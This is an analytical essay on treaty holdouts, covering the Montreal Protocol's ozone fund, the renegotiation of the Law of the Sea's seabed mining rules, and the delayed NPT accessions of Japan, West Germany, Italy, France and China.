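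Risk aversion can also reverse the ranking, because a cautious government values knowing the damage before it commits. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, reached much more favourable conclusions about learning, using a climate model in which world regions differ and can pay one another to cooperate. The pessimistic result therefore probably depends a good deal on assuming that countries are identical and cannot pay one another, which is true of few real negotiations.

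In the free-riding example, an eighth member would lose 0.85 by joining, but its restraint would be worth 0.15 to each of the other 19 countries, or 2.85 in total. If they paid it any amount between 0.85 and 2.85, everyone would gain. A state that understands this has a reason to hold out for a payment near 2.85.

### India, China and the ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required its members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, by the late 1990s. It gave developing countries ten extra years if they used less than 0.3 kg per person. India and China did not sign. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the switch to substitutes.

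China and India used few CFCs in 1987, but they had about two billion people between them. If each had used 0.3 kg per person a year, their combined use would have reached 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world used in 1986. The Montreal Protocol's members could not protect the ozone layer for long without them.

In May 1989, governments meeting in Helsinki agreed to look for ways to finance the switch in developing countries. The United States still opposed a new fund in the spring of 1990 but changed its position shortly before the members met in London that June. At that meeting, the members created a fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993. They agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined, an amount they had set with India and China in mind. China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, and the three-year total rose to $240 million.

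This is strong evidence of successful bargaining. Both governments had named a condition, and both joined within two years of getting it. The Helsinki declaration suggests that the members might have created some fund anyway, but they tied the extra $80 million to accessions. However, the members also made the treaty stricter in London, replacing the halving of CFC use with a complete phase-out, which developing countries had to finish by 2010.

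Delay was also becoming expensive. Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and planned to restrict goods that contained them. A country that hoped to export refrigerators had reason to join even without a fund. The fund and the trade restrictions probably worked together, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Industrial states and seabed mining

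The second case, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, took much longer. It opened for signature on 10 December 1982 and covers shipping, fishing, coastal zones and much else. Part XI set rules for mining the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. It created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and a company, the Enterprise, to mine on behalf of all states.

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, and Japan, France and Italy signed without ratifying. They objected to limits on production, a duty on private companies to sell technology to the Enterprise, the voting rules, and the cost. Member states would have had to lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee the other half. Each state's share would have matched its share of UN dues, which was a quarter for the United States.

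The industrial states could wait because, in Fearon's terms, they lost little each year without a deal. Metal prices were too low for anyone to mine the deep seabed, and in 1984 eight of these states, including the United States, agreed not to license overlapping sites.

The states that had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea faced a deadline. The convention needed 60 ratifications to enter into force, and Guyana supplied the sixtieth in November 1993. Almost all of the 60 were developing countries, and they would have had to run the International Seabed Authority from November 1994 without the states that had the money and the technology. Informal talks had begun under the UN Secretary-General in 1990. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly voted 121 to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt an agreement that rewrote Part XI, which covers seabed mining.

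The industrial states got most of what they wanted. The agreement removed the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It cut the application fee for one phase of work from $500,000 to $250,000 and dropped an annual charge of $1 million on each contractor. It also reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the state with the largest economy, the United States. Germany acceded in October 1994, Italy ratified in 1995, Japan and France ratified in 1996, and Britain acceded in 1997.

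Other changes also contributed to the concessions. The agreement's preamble refers to political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches. By 1994 the Soviet Union had collapsed and many developing countries had lost interest in state-run industry. Still, the concessions match the objections of 1982 so closely that the holdouts' refusal must have strongly influenced them.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it or the convention. American provisional membership of the Authority lapsed in 1998, and the country's reserved seat has been empty since. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law. Days later, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine in the Pacific. China's foreign ministry called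 the order a breach of international law. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which issues the permits, finished a rule that lets a company apply for exploration and commercial mining together.

### When holding out works

In both cases, members needed the states that stayed out. Most states that delay joining a treaty have no such leverage. Nobody had a reason to offer Trinidad and Tobago better terms for ratifying the NPT, for example. In the free-riding example, the seventh member matters far more than the eighth, because without a seventh the other six would give up.

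A holdout also needs terms that members can still change. The London meeting could add a fund by amending the protocol, and the General Assembly could rewrite Part XI because no one was yet mining under it. The NPT's amendment rules make its text almost impossible to change, so a state that wanted something in return for joining had to seek it through side arrangements, such as inspection agreements or aid.

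The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows that a veto alone isn't enough to win better terms. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, so each of them can block it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Pakistan, and none of the nine states has obtained a revised treaty by holding out. The negotiators had closed the text, and it is hard to see what the other members could offer a nuclear-armed state that wants to keep the right to test.

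Finally, the members must be able and willing to make concessions. Rich countries could easily afford $240 million over three years. Developing countries had no money to offer the industrial states, but they could give up rights that Part XI had promised them. A government that wants a demanding treaty can instead limit it to a few countries with similar preferences, as Helfer describes in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Members that can do without the holdout will often prefer this.

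Evidence from many treaties supports the idea that payments lead states to join. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) surveys statistical studies of environmental treaties. One study, covering 220 treaties and 162 countries, found that states were more likely to ratify treaties that offered developing countries financial or technical help. Another, covering 200 treaties, found that tighter obligations deterred states but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. These studies do not show whether a state gets more by holding out, since members often offer the help from the start.

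### Do concessions invite more delay?

Critics reply that concessions to holdouts encourage other governments to wait. If members give the last state to join better terms, each state has a reason to try to be last, and joining early looks like a mistake. In Fearon's model, states hold out longer when the gap between the better and the worse deal is larger. Governments also wait longer to join other treaties if they expect latecomers to get generous terms.

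The ozone negotiators took the worry about precedent seriously, and stated in the article creating the fund that it was without prejudice to future arrangements on other environmental issues. Two years later, developing countries obtained a clause in the UN climate convention saying that how far they carried out their commitments would depend on finance and technology from rich countries. They might have obtained it anyway, but the ozone fund probably helped their case.

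Even so, the ozone concession looks cheap. The extra $80 million was small compared with the damage that two billion people's CFCs could have done, and every UN member had joined the protocol by 2009. A policy of never paying holdouts would have protected the members' reputation for firmness but left the ozone layer at risk.

Concessions can be designed to reduce the reward for holding out. The ozone fund also paid for projects in developing countries that had joined early, such as Mexico, which ratified in March 1988, so they did not lose out by joining early. Setting a deadline on an offer can also help, if the holdout believes the deadline is real. Fearon describes how governments in the trade talks of the 1960s made their key concessions only when the American negotiators' legal authority was about to expire. Two rounds later, Congress extended that authority, and the talks ran past the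 original deadline.

It also matters whether the holdout has to join before it benefits. China and India could draw on the ozone fund only as members. The 1994 seabed agreement changed the rules for everyone, and the United States stayed out and kept its freedom to mine outside them. India's 2008 exemption from nuclear trade restrictions also risked letting a holdout benefit without ever joining, because it did not require India to join the NPT.

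## Why did Japan, West Germany and Italy sign the NPT early and ratify it late?

Japan, West Germany and Italy signed the NPT before it entered into force in March 1970, then took more than five years to ratify it. Of all the states that joined late, they came closest to waiting to learn. They mainly wanted to know how inspectors would treat their civilian nuclear industries, and they mostly knew by the end of 1973. Party politics, the need for Euratom members to ratify together and worries about fuel probably explain most of the remaining delay.

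Signing before the deadline let a government put off ratifying, which it could not do by acceding later. According to Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime*, a guide to 27 Japanese diplomatic documents, this was one reason Japan's Foreign Ministry pressed for signature. The governing Liberal Democratic Party agreed on condition that the government would review the treaty carefully before ratifying. Japan's ambassador in Washington, Takezo Shimoda, had argued against joining in July 1969. He thought Japan could use its signature as a bargaining chip in the talks on the return of Okinawa, which the United States still governed.

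### What they did not know

Article III required full-scope safeguards, but in 1970 nobody had written the agreements governing inspections. Japan planned to build many commercial reactors and fuel plants in the 1970s, and its companies feared that inspectors would interrupt work or leak company secrets. West Germany and Italy already had Euratom inspections and did not know how IAEA inspections would fit with them. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Japan's foreign minister in 1967 that Washington did not regard Euratom's safeguards as truly international.

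Japan had the opposite worry, that Euratom's members would get easier safeguards than Japan. When Japanese and West German experts met in Tokyo in March 1968, the Japanese said Euratom's safeguards were less strict than the IAEA's, which the Germans denied. Both governments attached conditions to their signatures. West Germany wanted a Euratom agreement first, and Japan said its own safeguards agreement must not put it at a substantial disadvantage compared with other parties, especially Euratom's members. Japan therefore could not judge its terms until Euratom's were settled.

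The second uncertainty was fuel supply. Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States, and no one knew whether suppliers would treat members better than non-members. In 1967 Japanese officials had suggested that the treaty ban nuclear exports to non-members, to give states a stronger incentive to join.

The governments were also unsure about their rivals and allies. In 1966 Japan asked that all nuclear-weapon states join, including China, which had first tested a bomb two years earlier. It also insisted on keeping the right to let the United States bring nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. Italy worried about the balance of power in Europe and the treaty's effect on European political cooperation. In *Memo on US NPT Proposal*, Albonetti (1966) warned the Italian government that signing could do harm and raised the idea of a "European clause".

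### How they got their answers

The IAEA's member states drew up a model safeguards agreement in 1971. Euratom and its non-nuclear members signed an agreement based on it in April 1973, which met West Germany's condition. In November 1973 Japan and the IAEA agreed in principle that inspectors would use the same methods and do the same amount of work in Japan as in Euratom countries. In return, Japan had to organise a national system to account for its nuclear material.

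Japan used the delay to bargain as well as to learn. Its officials held only "preliminary" talks with the IAEA because they reasoned that formal negotiations would start the treaty's eighteen-month deadline for bringing an agreement into force. By February 1974 the head of the IAEA's negotiating team, David Fischer, was warning that Japan would face substantial consequences if it failed to ratify after the concessions the IAEA had made. This is good evidence that delaying ratification improved Japan's terms. West Germany's influence on Euratom's terms is harder to measure, since it negotiated as one of several members.

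Japan's Foreign Ministry reviewed its other conditions in an internal paper, *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975, Wilson Center Digital Archive). On disarmament, the ministry listed the American-Soviet agreements of 1971 to 1974. On security, it cited Japan's new diplomatic relations with China, the easing of tension between the nuclear powers and the alliance with the United States. China and France were still outside the treaty, so Japan ratified without getting everything it had asked for in 1966.

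The American guarantee had also been less clear than Japan's public debate suggested. In January 1972 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked President Nixon whether Japan should ratify. Nixon replied that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned". Sato said that only inspections were holding up ratification. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, privately confirmed Nixon's advice to Sato in 1972 and 1973, while the State Department mildly favoured ratification. Japanese opponents of the treaty later argued that Washington did not want Japan to ratify.

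The table divides each delay at the point when the government knew the main terms of inspection.

| State | Main terms known | Years from signature to that point | Years from that point to ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | April 1973 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Italy | April 1973 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Japan | November 1973 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Learning and bargaining over inspections can explain roughly 60% of each delay. They cannot easily explain the rest, because the governments ratified without waiting to see how the new inspections worked in practice. Italy, for example, ratified almost two years before its safeguards agreement, which the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor dates to 21 February 1977.

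By the spring of 1974, when its parliament had approved the treaty, West Germany was probably waiting for Italy and had little left to learn. Other governments had told Italy that the Euratom agreement could not take effect until all the affected states had joined. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg all deposited their instruments of ratification on 2 May 1975.

### Did India's test make waiting more attractive?

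India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses diplomatic records to study how the test affected NPT ratifications elsewhere. Officials were soon asking, "Is the NPT dead?" The British Foreign Office feared that one state after another would build a bomb, and some Japanese officials thought the chance to stop the spread of nuclear weapons might be lost for good.

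The test made ratification less attractive at first. Italian newspapers and journals argued for weeks about nuclear policy, and one essay collection included a call for Italy to build its own nuclear weapons. Roberto Ducci, a senior Foreign Ministry official who already disliked the treaty, said the explosion had made it harder to send the treaty to parliament. In Japan, Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka said in June 1974 that the government was seriously reconsidering ratification. Politicians on the right of his party began to argue openly for keeping a nuclear option.

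But India's test also made the supplier states act. In 1969 Nixon had ruled out pressing other countries to ratify. Five days after the explosion, Kissinger, on Nixon's behalf, ordered a review of that policy. By August, Fred Ikle, who now headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to concentrate on Japan and Italy because they were close to a decision. American officials then hinted that treaty members would find it easier to get nuclear fuel and technology. Because its nuclear exports had helped India, Canada went further and made sales conditional on ratification.

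Italy was vulnerable to pressure because the oil crisis had led it to plan a large expansion of nuclear power. Its state electricity company wanted American credit for four plants, and Ikle warned an Italian diplomat in January 1975 that relations over credit and nuclear cooperation could deteriorate. In March, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, said he would consider uranium sales only after Italy ratified. Italian officials tried to have the Euratom safeguards apply to Italy without ratification, which would have secured its fuel while leaving it outside the treaty. The other governments refused, and the Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975.

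Prime Minister Aldo Moro told Italy's ambassador in Tokyo that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned" uranium deliveries on ratification. Moro had less reason to blame foreigners for an unpopular decision when explaining it to his own diplomat than he would have had in public, and the timing is consistent with his account. Without the pressure, Italy would probably have ratified later or not at all. Gaja and Ducci, the two officials who led the resistance in the Foreign Ministry, never changed their minds.

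The evidence for Japan is more mixed. In 1974 the United States offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which was a party to the treaty, and this weakened the argument that Japan needed to ratify to secure its fuel. The argument became stronger again when the United States demanded inspections of all nuclear plants in both countries and the deals stalled. The main supplier states also met in London in November 1975, and Japanese companies became convinced that future supplies depended on ratification. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, and President Ford made clear that they wanted Japan to ratify.

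However, Japan was already under some pressure before the Indian test. Fischer's warning came three months earlier, and since 1971 the American government had been able to suspend enriched uranium sales that conflicted with its NPT duties. Domestic politics also affected the timing. Takeo Miki, who became prime minister in December 1974, announced the next month that he was determined to ratify, but it took him another 17 months, largely because he had to win over rivals and right-wing members of his own party.

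South Korea, which had signed in 1968, shows the effect of supplier pressure most clearly, though it had no evident interest in learning more about the treaty. On 6 January 1975 Canada's foreign minister wrote that Canada would sell it a reactor only if it ratified. South Korean ministers agreed to recommend ratification on 23 January, and the country ratified in April. The Canadian embassy heard that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify before a resolution to delay a reactor loan came in the US Congress on 7 March. Many scholars nonetheless credit that resolution with the ratification. South Korea kept a secret weapons programme going until December 1976, so ratification alone did not end its nuclear option.

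The same explosion therefore encouraged delay by making a weapons option look more useful and the treaty less durable, but it also discouraged delay by leading suppliers to increase what a state lost by waiting. In the earlier worked example, waiting was worth 13 more than joining at once when the programme had a 0.4 chance of proving valuable. If bad news raises that chance to 0.5, the advantage of waiting grows to 17.5. Suppliers can still get the state to join if they threaten it with a loss of more than 17.5 for waiting.

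In a January 1975 paper, Japan's Foreign Ministry explicitly weighed the disadvantages of staying outside the treaty, though without numbers. It warned that these might increase, and that Japan would miss the first review conference that May. It dismissed the "freedom" to build nuclear weapons as a bargaining chip, because Japan could not realistically use it. The ministry already favoured ratification, so the paper is weaker evidence of how the cabinet decided.

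O'Mahoney's findings conflict with statistical work by Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that NPT members were on average no more likely than other states to receive civilian nuclear technology. O'Mahoney suggests that the states most afraid of losing supplies joined before suppliers had to act, so the effect of successful threats doesn't appear in the trade figures. This seems plausible for the three states he studied, but three cases are too few to show that it is generally true.

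### Could they have learned from inside the treaty?

A government that can join a treaty for a limited time can learn how it works without first waiting outside. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models two states that don't know how an agreement will divide its gains between them. They can make the agreement permanent, or limit its term and renegotiate once they have seen the results. A limited term is more valuable when the division is more uncertain. Noise, meaning other events that also affect the results, reduces that value because the states learn less about the agreement itself.

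Suppose two states plan to share a gain of 10 a year equally for two years, but one will actually get 8 and the other 2, and neither knows which. If each state values a gain by its square root, a common way to represent risk aversion, an even chance of 8 or 2 is worth the same as a certain 4.5. Renegotiating after the first year would let each secure 5 for the second, a gain of 0.5, so they should plan to do it if each would lose less than that in the process. If noise means they can identify the winner correctly only three times in four after a year, and they adjust the shares so that each again expects 5, the gain from renegotiating falls to about 0.04.

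Koremenos uses the NPT as her main case, and its negotiating history partly supports her. According to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, the American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 had no time limit. Italy's delegate objected that this would put future generations in an "iron corset". Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with each state free to leave on six months' notice. West Germany wanted a term of five to ten years, partly because it feared falling behind in nuclear technology. The negotiators settled on 25 years, much longer than the five-year average that Koremenos later found for security treaties with limited terms.

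The 25-year term did not solve the three governments' problem, because they still delayed ratification. It would have bound them until 1995, but they needed about four years to learn the terms of inspection. They could learn these terms before ratifying, because their officials could read and help negotiate the model agreement and Euratom's agreement. A five-year term would have fit Koremenos's argument better. It would have ended in 1975, when West Germany and Italy ratified.

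The term also gave each state less freedom than Italy had wanted. The Soviet Union rejected an easy exit at the end of the first period, and the parties could not use the 1995 vote to change the treaty. Helfer explains that easy exit encourages more states to join but gives members less reason to invest in a treaty that others may leave.

Some of the uncertainty was also different from the kind in Koremenos's model. Takeda cites a Japanese memorandum of December 1966 that favoured a limited term so that Japan could change its policy later. Japan wanted to stay free to respond to changes in its security, some of which would have nothing to do with the treaty. Such changes create noise, and Koremenos's model predicts that noise makes a limited term less useful. Mohamed Shaker, who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations, gives a simpler reason for the length of the term, which is that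 the nuclear age was only about 25 years old.

By 1995 Germany, Italy and other American allies no longer opposed a permanent treaty. Koremenos would expect this if they had learned that the treaty did little harm to their industries or to European integration. But Onderco also credits American military aid, security guarantees and a growing distaste for nuclear weapons, all of which could have changed their minds even if they had learned nothing about the treaty. For Japan, the right to withdraw may have mattered more than the 1995 vote. The Foreign Ministry answered critics who wanted to keep the nuclear option by pointing out that Japan could leave the treaty in an extreme emergency.

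## What did France and China gain by staying out until 1992?

Japan, West Germany and Italy delayed joining the NPT mainly over inspections. France and China did not have this concern, because both had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and could keep their arsenals and avoid full-scope safeguards whenever they joined. They still stayed outside for 22 years, though neither seems to have been waiting for more information. France gained little from the delay beyond a reputation for independence. China gained more, because it could help Pakistan's weapons programme without breaking a treaty promise.

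### A place that did not lapse

France first tested a nuclear weapon on 13 February 1960 and China on 16 October 1964, both well before the cut-off that India missed. Either could have joined the treaty in 1970 or 2020 with the same status as in 1992.

Membership also restricts a nuclear-weapon state very little, except that it can no longer help others build the bomb or export without safeguards. In January 1992 the French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, presented the accession bill (Sénat, *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération*, 1992) and told parliament that joining would bring no additional constraints or inspections. France would also go on testing, as the treaty's existing nuclear-weapon members had done.

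France and China also lost little by waiting because they were nuclear-weapon states. Article III restricts exports only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so members could sell the two countries reactors and fuel without safeguards before they joined. Italy, a non-nuclear-weapon state, lacked this protection when Canada and the United States threatened its supplies in 1975.

In the earlier worked example, a state that joined gave up a programme worth 46 on average for benefits worth 60. France and China would have kept their programmes even if they had joined, so if membership had been worth anything like 60 to them, they should have joined at once, whatever they might have learned by waiting. Membership must therefore have been worth very little to them, or they must have highly valued the few things they would have lost by joining.

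### France promises to act as if bound

*A project that, in its letter if not its spirit*, the historian Jonathan Hunt's Wilson Center guide to declassified French documents, describes the advice of Francis Perrin, the head of France's atomic energy commission, in early 1967. Perrin did not recommend signing, but he thought France should declare publicly that it would never give nuclear weapons to other countries or help them build any. He feared a West German bomb most, because it would end France's dominant political position among the six members of the European Communities.

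In April 1968, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out its view of the treaty for French embassies in *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Its officials thought the Soviet Union mainly wanted West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons permanently. They objected that Washington and Moscow were using the treaty to "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States". France had refused to take part in the Geneva negotiations, and the officials concluded that the treaty would have no implications for France.

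France had a chance to damage the treaty that spring. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had drafted a Security Council resolution to reassure states that gave up nuclear weapons, and only France was in a position to veto it. Taiwan, which held China's seat, welcomed anything that Beijing opposed. French government lawyers warned that nuclear powers might use the resolution to justify preventive war, but they did not recommend a veto. Hunt attributes this restraint to France's hope that the treaty would restrain West Germany and its wish to protect its own supply of American nuclear material.

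On 12 June 1968 France's delegate, Armand Bérard, told the General Assembly that France would not sign the treaty but would behave exactly like the states that joined. This promise made France an unusual free rider. France got what it most wanted from the treaty when West Germany ratified in 1975, but it had accepted no legal duty itself, so it could decide for itself what its promise meant.

France's attitude also had a good deal to do with pride. Michel Debré, one of President de Gaulle's closest political allies, wrote to him in August 1968 that French policy came down to the general's own formula that France must be "a nation with free hands". Debré added that the government had to understand the limits of France's power.

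### What France did with its freedom

French nuclear exports caused the most trouble. According to Cabanel, the senator who reported on the accession bill, planned sales to South Africa and Pakistan drew international attention in the mid-1970s. In September 1976 France set up a council under the president to control nuclear exports, and in 1978 it joined other suppliers in adopting common guidelines.

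Until 1991, however, France refused to make its nuclear sales conditional on full-scope safeguards, although the United States wanted it to. French officials argued that buyers the West turned away would trade with one another or with China, or build their own plants beyond the reach of inspectors. The argument had some merit, though it also suited France's nuclear industry.

France could have followed this policy inside the treaty, since Article III requires safeguards only on the items supplied. In June 1975, less than two months after ratifying, West Germany agreed to sell uranium enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which had not joined the treaty.

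The same is true of testing, which the NPT does not ban. France tested underground from 1975, cut its yearly number of tests from eight to six in 1990, and suspended testing in April 1992, before acceding. According to *Les premières décisions françaises* (2026), published by France's atomic energy commission (CEA), the prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, linked the suspension to progress on disarmament, six months after a similar Soviet announcement. France resumed testing in September 1995, as a member of the NPT, and exploded six more devices by January 1996.

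Staying outside the NPT gave France almost no practical freedom that nuclear-weapon states inside it lacked. The main difference was that other governments could not accuse France of breaking the treaty when they disliked its exports.

### Why France changed its mind

By the spring of 1991 French officials were ready to accept the American rule on exports, but existing deals with India and Pakistan stood in the way. The NonPro Archive's *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* summarises a British record, dated 8 May 1991, of a talk between R.H. Smith and a French counterpart, M. Thiobaud. France supplied India with nuclear fuel under renewable contracts, and it had an agreement in principle with Pakistan but no contract yet.

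France was choosing between joining the NPT at once and putting off the decision until 1994. Officials worried about France's isolation because the European Community was moving towards a common foreign and security policy. Cabanel's list of members shows that after Spain joined in November 1987, France was the only one of the Community's twelve members outside the treaty.

Less than four weeks later, on 3 June 1991, President Mitterrand announced that France would join. *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) quoted Claire Tréan of Le Monde, who wrote that the decision would put "no new constraint on France" but should make it more credible on disarmament. France did not promise to reduce its own arsenal. A British minister told the House of Commons a week later that France would enter nuclear disarmament talks only when others had met the conditions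 it had set in 1983 (Hansard, 1991). One was that the superpowers narrow the gap between their arsenals and those of the other nuclear powers.

France's change in export policy had more effect than its accession. France accepted the full-scope rule at the G7's London summit in July 1991 and made it official on 24 September. French companies could no longer sign new contracts for sensitive nuclear items with India, Pakistan, Israel, Algeria or Cuba, except for the safety of existing plants. The NonPro Archive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023) describes a meeting of nuclear suppliers that October, at which Germany proposed adding the rule to their common guidelines.

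In May, French officials were ready to adopt the export rule while still undecided about the treaty, so accession probably did not cause the rule, although Cabanel presents it as a result. The end of the Cold War and pressure from European partners more likely led to both decisions.

### China

China opposed the treaty more fiercely than France did, attacking the idea as a new form of colonialism. According to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*, China's declared policy in the 1960s was to support the spread of nuclear weapons in order to break the superpowers' hegemony.

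In the 1980s China accepted parts of the system while remaining outside the treaty. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and signed a safeguards agreement in 1988 that took effect in 1989. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs emphasises that China placed civilian nuclear facilities under safeguards voluntarily. Membership gave China a voice in the agency that inspected other countries, but China had not promised to stop helping them build weapons.

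During the same decade China directly supported Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. According to The National Interest, some of this activity would clearly have violated the NPT if China had been a member. China also supplied a reactor to Algeria, which worried French senators when they discussed the accession bill in 1992. Pakistan was China's partner against India, with which China had fought a border war in 1962. A ban on such help would have been a real loss to China, so this is the clearest case of either state using a freedom it would have lost by joining.

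China announced its decision on 10 August 1991, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu. *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Arms Control and Disarmament)* (1991), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Premier Li Peng told Kaifu that China was already carrying out the treaty in practice. France had long made the same claim, with better reason. Li also asked Japan to urge other nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but said this was not a condition. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reports that a Chinese spokesman later ruled out any conditions.

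China's legislature approved the treaty on 29 December 1991, and the country acceded in March 1992. Neither China nor France obtained any change in the terms. Both had complained for years that the treaty was unfair, but there is little sign that they stayed out to improve it.

### The test ban and the biological weapons treaty

France and China also held back from joining the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. This helps to show how far their complaints about the NPT explain their delay in joining it.

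| Treaty | What it bans | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | All but underground nuclear tests | Never joined; last atmospheric test in 1974 | Never joined; last atmospheric test in 1980 |
| NPT (1968) | For nuclear-weapon states, helping others to get the bomb | Acceded in August 1992 | Acceded in March 1992 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing or holding biological weapons | Acceded in September 1984 | Acceded in November 1984 |
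| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear explosions | Signed in 1996, ratified in 1998 | Signed in 1996, has not ratified |

Staying out had a clear purpose at first, because the test ban would have restricted both states severely. China exploded its first device, above ground, only fourteen months after the treaty opened for signature, and France was still developing its arsenal. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already tested extensively in the atmosphere and could continue underground. In 1992 Cabanel suggested that France consider joining, since it no longer tested above ground, but France never joined. By then joining would not have changed its conduct, so it would have had little to gain.

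The atmospheric tests spread fallout to other countries. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its tests in the Pacific. France then publicly said it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and in December 1974 the court held that these statements were legally binding. By that reasoning, France's 1968 promise to behave like an NPT member may also have bound it, although no government asked a court to decide.

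The Biological Weapons Convention gives no members special privileges, so neither France nor China could object to it as discriminatory. France disliked the convention's lack of inspections but passed a law banning biological weapons at home in June 1972, much as it accepted the substance of the NPT while refusing to sign it. Both states acceded to the convention in 1984 on the 1972 terms. Diploweb's *France and disarmament from one century to another* attributes France's late entry into both the convention and the NPT to its criticism of American and Soviet arms control.

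France and China waited twelve years to join the Biological Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member, and about twenty-four to join the NPT, which does not. The NPT's unequal treatment may therefore have lengthened the delay, but it cannot be the whole explanation, especially as it worked in their favour.

The limits each treaty would have placed on China explain its record better. Gill and Medeiros note in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China had joined several nuclear agreements that did not limit its own arsenal, such as those on outer space, Antarctica and the seabed. They identify the 1996 test ban as the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons. China signed only after a final test in July 1996, and France had finished its last test series that January.

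Accession to the NPT did not slow China's testing. It carried out two underground tests in 1992, and the Nautilus Institute puts the yield of the first at about 660 kilotons, far above the 150-kiloton limit that Washington and Moscow had set for their own underground tests. The pressure that later helped to stop the tests came from Japan, which suspended grant aid to China after a test in May 1995, and from protests that spread in Central Asia near the Chinese test site.

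### Why 1991?

The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for France's original position. In 1968 French officials had objected to a world under joint American and Soviet control, and by 1991 that world was disappearing. This explains why France reconsidered in the early 1990s rather than the early 1980s, but not why Mitterrand made his announcement in the month he did. The superpowers did not sign their treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons until 31 July 1991, eight weeks after his announcement, and by France's own account they had not yet met its conditions on disarmament.

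The Gulf War of early 1991, in which Western troops faced weapons that their own countries had sold to Iraq, probably influenced the timing of France's accession. President Bush presented an arms control plan for the Middle East on 29 May, which French officials called "insufficiently ambitious". Mitterrand answered five days later with a worldwide plan that included France joining the NPT. It would have been awkward to ask other states to accept more controls while France stayed outside the main nuclear treaty. The government, however, described a more gradual process. In a written reply published as the Assemblée nationale's *Traite de non-proliferation nucleaire*, it called accession the logical next step after a European declaration on non-proliferation in June 1990.

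The explanation that best fits the evidence is that China joined because of its isolation after the army killed pro-democracy protesters in June 1989. Li announced the decision during a visit by Kaifu, the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit Beijing since the killings. A senior American official had gone to Beijing in the June before the announcement to urge China to join. Gill and Medeiros see the accession as part of a diplomatic offensive to repair China's image.

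South Africa's accession on 10 July 1991 came too late to explain the French decision. It may have added to the pressure on China, but Li did not mention it in the Japanese record. France's decision put more pressure on China, because it left China as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that had not agreed to join.

The approach of the 1995 conference on extending the treaty gave both states another reason to join. Preparations were due to begin in 1993, so a state that joined in 1994, the later date French officials had considered, could still have voted but would have missed the early talks. In August 1992 the US State Department said France's accession would encourage others to join before the conference. The conference explains why neither could comfortably wait much longer, but not why both moved to join in the summer of 1991.

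The strongest explanation for why France and China joined is that staying out became more damaging as others joined. Spain's accession left France as the only European Community member outside the treaty, and France's announcement that it would join left China as the only nuclear-weapon state outside it. A government that cared about its standing could no longer point to respected states that had also stayed out.

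### What they learned, and what the delay cost others

After 1968, the one important thing France had to learn was whether the treaty would bind West Germany. It found out in May 1975, but took another sixteen years to decide to join. By the time it sent an observer to the 1990 review conference, the treaty had more than 140 members and had lasted twenty years. No evidence suggests that the government changed its mind because of something it learned late in that period. Mitterrand had been president since 1981, and reversing a Gaullist position that did France little harm is unlikely to have been urgent.

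China may have learned more than France by waiting. It had favoured the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but had reason to reconsider as more of its neighbours became able to build them. Its nuclear help to Pakistan in the 1980s suggests that any change of mind was far from complete. For both states, the wish to keep their freedom of action explains the delay better than learning does.

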